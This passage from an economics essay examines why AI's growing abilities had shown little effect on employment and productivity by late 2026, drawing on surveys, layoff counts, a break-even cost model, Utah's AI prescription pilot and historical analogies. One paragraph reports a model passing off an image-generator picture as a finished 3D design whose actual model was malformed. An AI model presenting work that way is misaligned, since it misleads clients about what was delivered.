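| Gallup | Employees | 53% use it at work at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | People reporting on their companies | 37% see any effect on operating profit |

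The Census figure, which Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), is a share of firms, so a café with four staff counts as much as a bank with 40,000, and most firms are small. The share is rising gradually and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Gallup's figures, from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), are higher partly because large employers have more of the employees, and partly because someone who asks a chatbot for help twice a year counts as a user, whether or not their employer knows. The 16% who use AI every day are a better guide to how much work has changed, though that figure doesn't distinguish a lawyer who uses AI to check spelling from one who uses it to write contracts.

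McKinsey's question in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring economic effect. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37% while AI improved enormously. This seems to be strong evidence of a bottleneck, with two caveats. The share includes every company that notices any effect, so it could stay flat while the effects grew at companies already counted. And if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition passes the savings to customers and leaves profits about where they were.

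### Jobs and output

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so AI had clearly not replaced a large part of the workforce. Hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That change is much smaller than the survey's normal error, so it indicates only a flat month.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so AI would account for roughly one layoff or dismissal in 300.

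The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A chief executive who has to cut staff anyway may prefer to credit AI, which sounds better to investors than weak sales. But the count also misses jobs that firms hand over to AI when someone leaves, because nobody is laid off. Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above trend. That figure can't be directly compared with the layoff count, which adds up dismissals over three and a half years, because many of the people dismissed will have found other work, while the construction figure covers jobs that exist now. Still, the effect of data centre construction on employment has so far been at least as visible as the effect of AI use.

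Researchers with better data have found small effects overall and a larger one among the young. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. It found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied, two years after ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Both findings could be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. But both studies cover AI systems from 2025 and earlier, which failed at nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

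Even a real effect of AI on productivity would be hard to detect. In a survey in late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that generative AI saved workers about 1.4% of all working hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.4% over two years. American productivity growth regularly changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. Total output is no easier to interpret, because a new data centre adds to it in the year builders finish it, whether or not anyone later uses the AI productively.

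On this evidence, AI explains a small part of the recent change in employment, and nobody can yet trace much of the change in productivity to it. The figures could include an undetected gain of one or two per cent, but growth of 30% a year would be obvious.

### When a cheap machine is not worth trying

AI often costs far less than a professional, so it may seem odd that firms don't at least try it on everything. Errors are the main reason. Suppose a client lets AI attempt a project, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. Let $H$ be the freelancer's price, $a$ the cost of running the AI, $c$ the cost of checking and $p$ the chance that the AI succeeds. Trying the AI first saves money only if

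$$a + c + (1-p)H < H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a + c < pH.$$

With the success rates and prices from the Remote Labor Index, the most that a client should spend on running and checking the AI is:

| Chance of success | Median project (\$200) | Average project (\$633) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | \$5 | \$16 |
| 15.8% (mid-2026) | \$32 | \$100 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | \$83 | \$261 |
| 90% | \$180 | \$569 |

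The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to \$150 a project. A client who spent close to that in mid-2026 would have done better to hire the freelancer directly, even on the average project and even if checking the AI's work cost nothing. By November the calculation had changed considerably. A steady rise in ability can therefore lead to almost no adoption for a while and then quite a lot.

The formula assumes that the client can't tell in advance which projects will succeed. In practice, people learn what AI is good at, so they use it to separate a singer's voice from a recording, for example, but not to draw floor plans. This is presumably one reason its use is so uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and they expect use to become more uneven.

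Checking an AI's work can be the hard part. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The client would have to open the model and know what to look for to notice the problem. Using another AI to check the work doesn't help much yet, since an AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while human judges passed only 6.3%. Lean proofs are much easier to check because a computer can confirm them, even when they run to 17 million lines that nobody understands.

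Firms can also be made to pay for the errors that get through. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the principle gives any firm a reason to have a person check an AI's answers before customers see them, which uses up part of the saving from automation.

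Customers may object as well. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting again so customers could always reach a person.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Licensing is easiest to study in Utah, where a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) sets out the terms. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

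1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

For the first 500 patients, the AI saves hardly any of the reviewing doctor's attention. Patients get their cream sooner from the 101st onwards, but most of the economic gain comes only in the third stage. Each stage ends after a set number of patients, not on a set date, so the wait depends on demand. Reaching the third stage would take 50 days at ten patients a day, or five days at a hundred a day. Either pace is much faster than that of the institutions More had in mind in 1998.

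It also takes many cases to establish that an AI can be trusted. If a reviewer finds no serious error in $n$ cases, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about $3/n$. A hundred clean cases rule out rates above 3%, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6%. That may be enough for a skin cream, but for a drug that could kill if prescribed carelessly, a regulator might want to rule out more than one serious error in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean cases. A more capable AI makes fewer errors, but showing this takes just as long without more patients or other evidence that the regulator accepts. This delay is therefore like waiting for an experiment, and it gets longer when errors are more dangerous.

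Regulators also give permission narrowly. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but renewing a prescription is a different and easier decision than starting a treatment. An AI that could treat a thousand diseases might need many such approvals in each of the fifty states. Regulators could grant them in batches once they had some experience, and a state that wanted the business might move early, as Utah did.

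### Electric motors and office computers

Useful inventions normally take a long time to affect the economy. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly electricity spread through American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. At the end of the century, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose sharply, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

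The early electric motors worked well, but at first owners just used one big motor to replace the steam engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the factory. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, which let builders put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners whose steam-powered plants still made money had little reason to switch quickly.

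Computers, More's own example, followed a similar course. The payoff came in the mid-1990s, when American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, and stayed high for roughly a decade. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why measured productivity can fall first. Firms spend time and money on new procedures and training, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment, so the cost shows up years before the benefit.

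ChatGPT was four years old at the end of November 2026. Four years is short compared with forty, or even fifteen, so the lack of a visible effect is unremarkable. AI has spread much faster than motors did if we count people who have tried it. But the fair comparison with David's 5% would be the share of all work that AI does, which Gallup's figures for daily users don't measure.

I would not expect AI to take forty years, and the history gives a specific reason.

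Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from waiting for old buildings and engines to wear out, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that firms already have. Firms also had to reorganise work to use electricity, and that could slow AI too, at least until machines can do the reorganising.

### Restraint, missing ability or delay

The gap between AI's achievements in mathematics and its effect on employment has at least three possible explanations, with very different implications for takeoff. Economic constraints may be holding back AI that could already do much more. AI may still lack abilities that most jobs need. Or firms may have what they need but still be slowly adapting, in which case the effects are still to come.

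| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Use jumps where a permit, a price or a liability rule changes, even if the AI stays the same |
| Missing ability | Use jumps when a better AI arrives, mainly in the tasks it has newly mastered |
| Delay | Gains keep growing at firms that adopted early, even if neither the AI nor the rules change |

Missing ability seems to explain the most about why AI had not spread further by late 2026. Fable 5.2 still failed at nearly three fifths of freelance projects that required only acceptable work, with no licence or reorganisation. Epoch AI's staff had every reason to hand over their tasks but could hand over only one, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single try, and Epoch began using AI for that step in its daily work. This fits the pattern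 in the second row, though the evidence comes from one small and unusually keen organisation. Even Anthropic, which needs nobody's permission to use its own AI, had not fully automated any of the work of building its models.

The explanations overlap. Utah requires a doctor because the AI might be wrong, so a more reliable AI would face looser requirements. A firm may put off reorganising because it expects a much better model in six months.

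The Utah pilot could show on a small scale whether ability, rules or habit limits the use of AI. If physicians overturn many of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI lacks ability. If they overturn almost none and use rises steeply once they review fewer prescriptions, the rules were limiting use. If the rules relax and the prescriptions are sound, but patients still go to their doctors for years, the cause is habit. For the wider economy, the most useful data would cover both how well AI does each task and how much firms use it for that task. Anthropic has started to publish success rates for the tasks people give Claude, and argues that these give a more accurate picture of which tasks might be automated. Someone would have to match these rates to records of firms that did and did not adopt AI, and follow the same firms for several years.

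Missing ability may not explain AI's limited spread for much longer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. If it passes 90% and the Census, Gallup and McKinsey figures barely move over the following two years, economic restraint will have had its first real test against capable machines, at least in freelance work.
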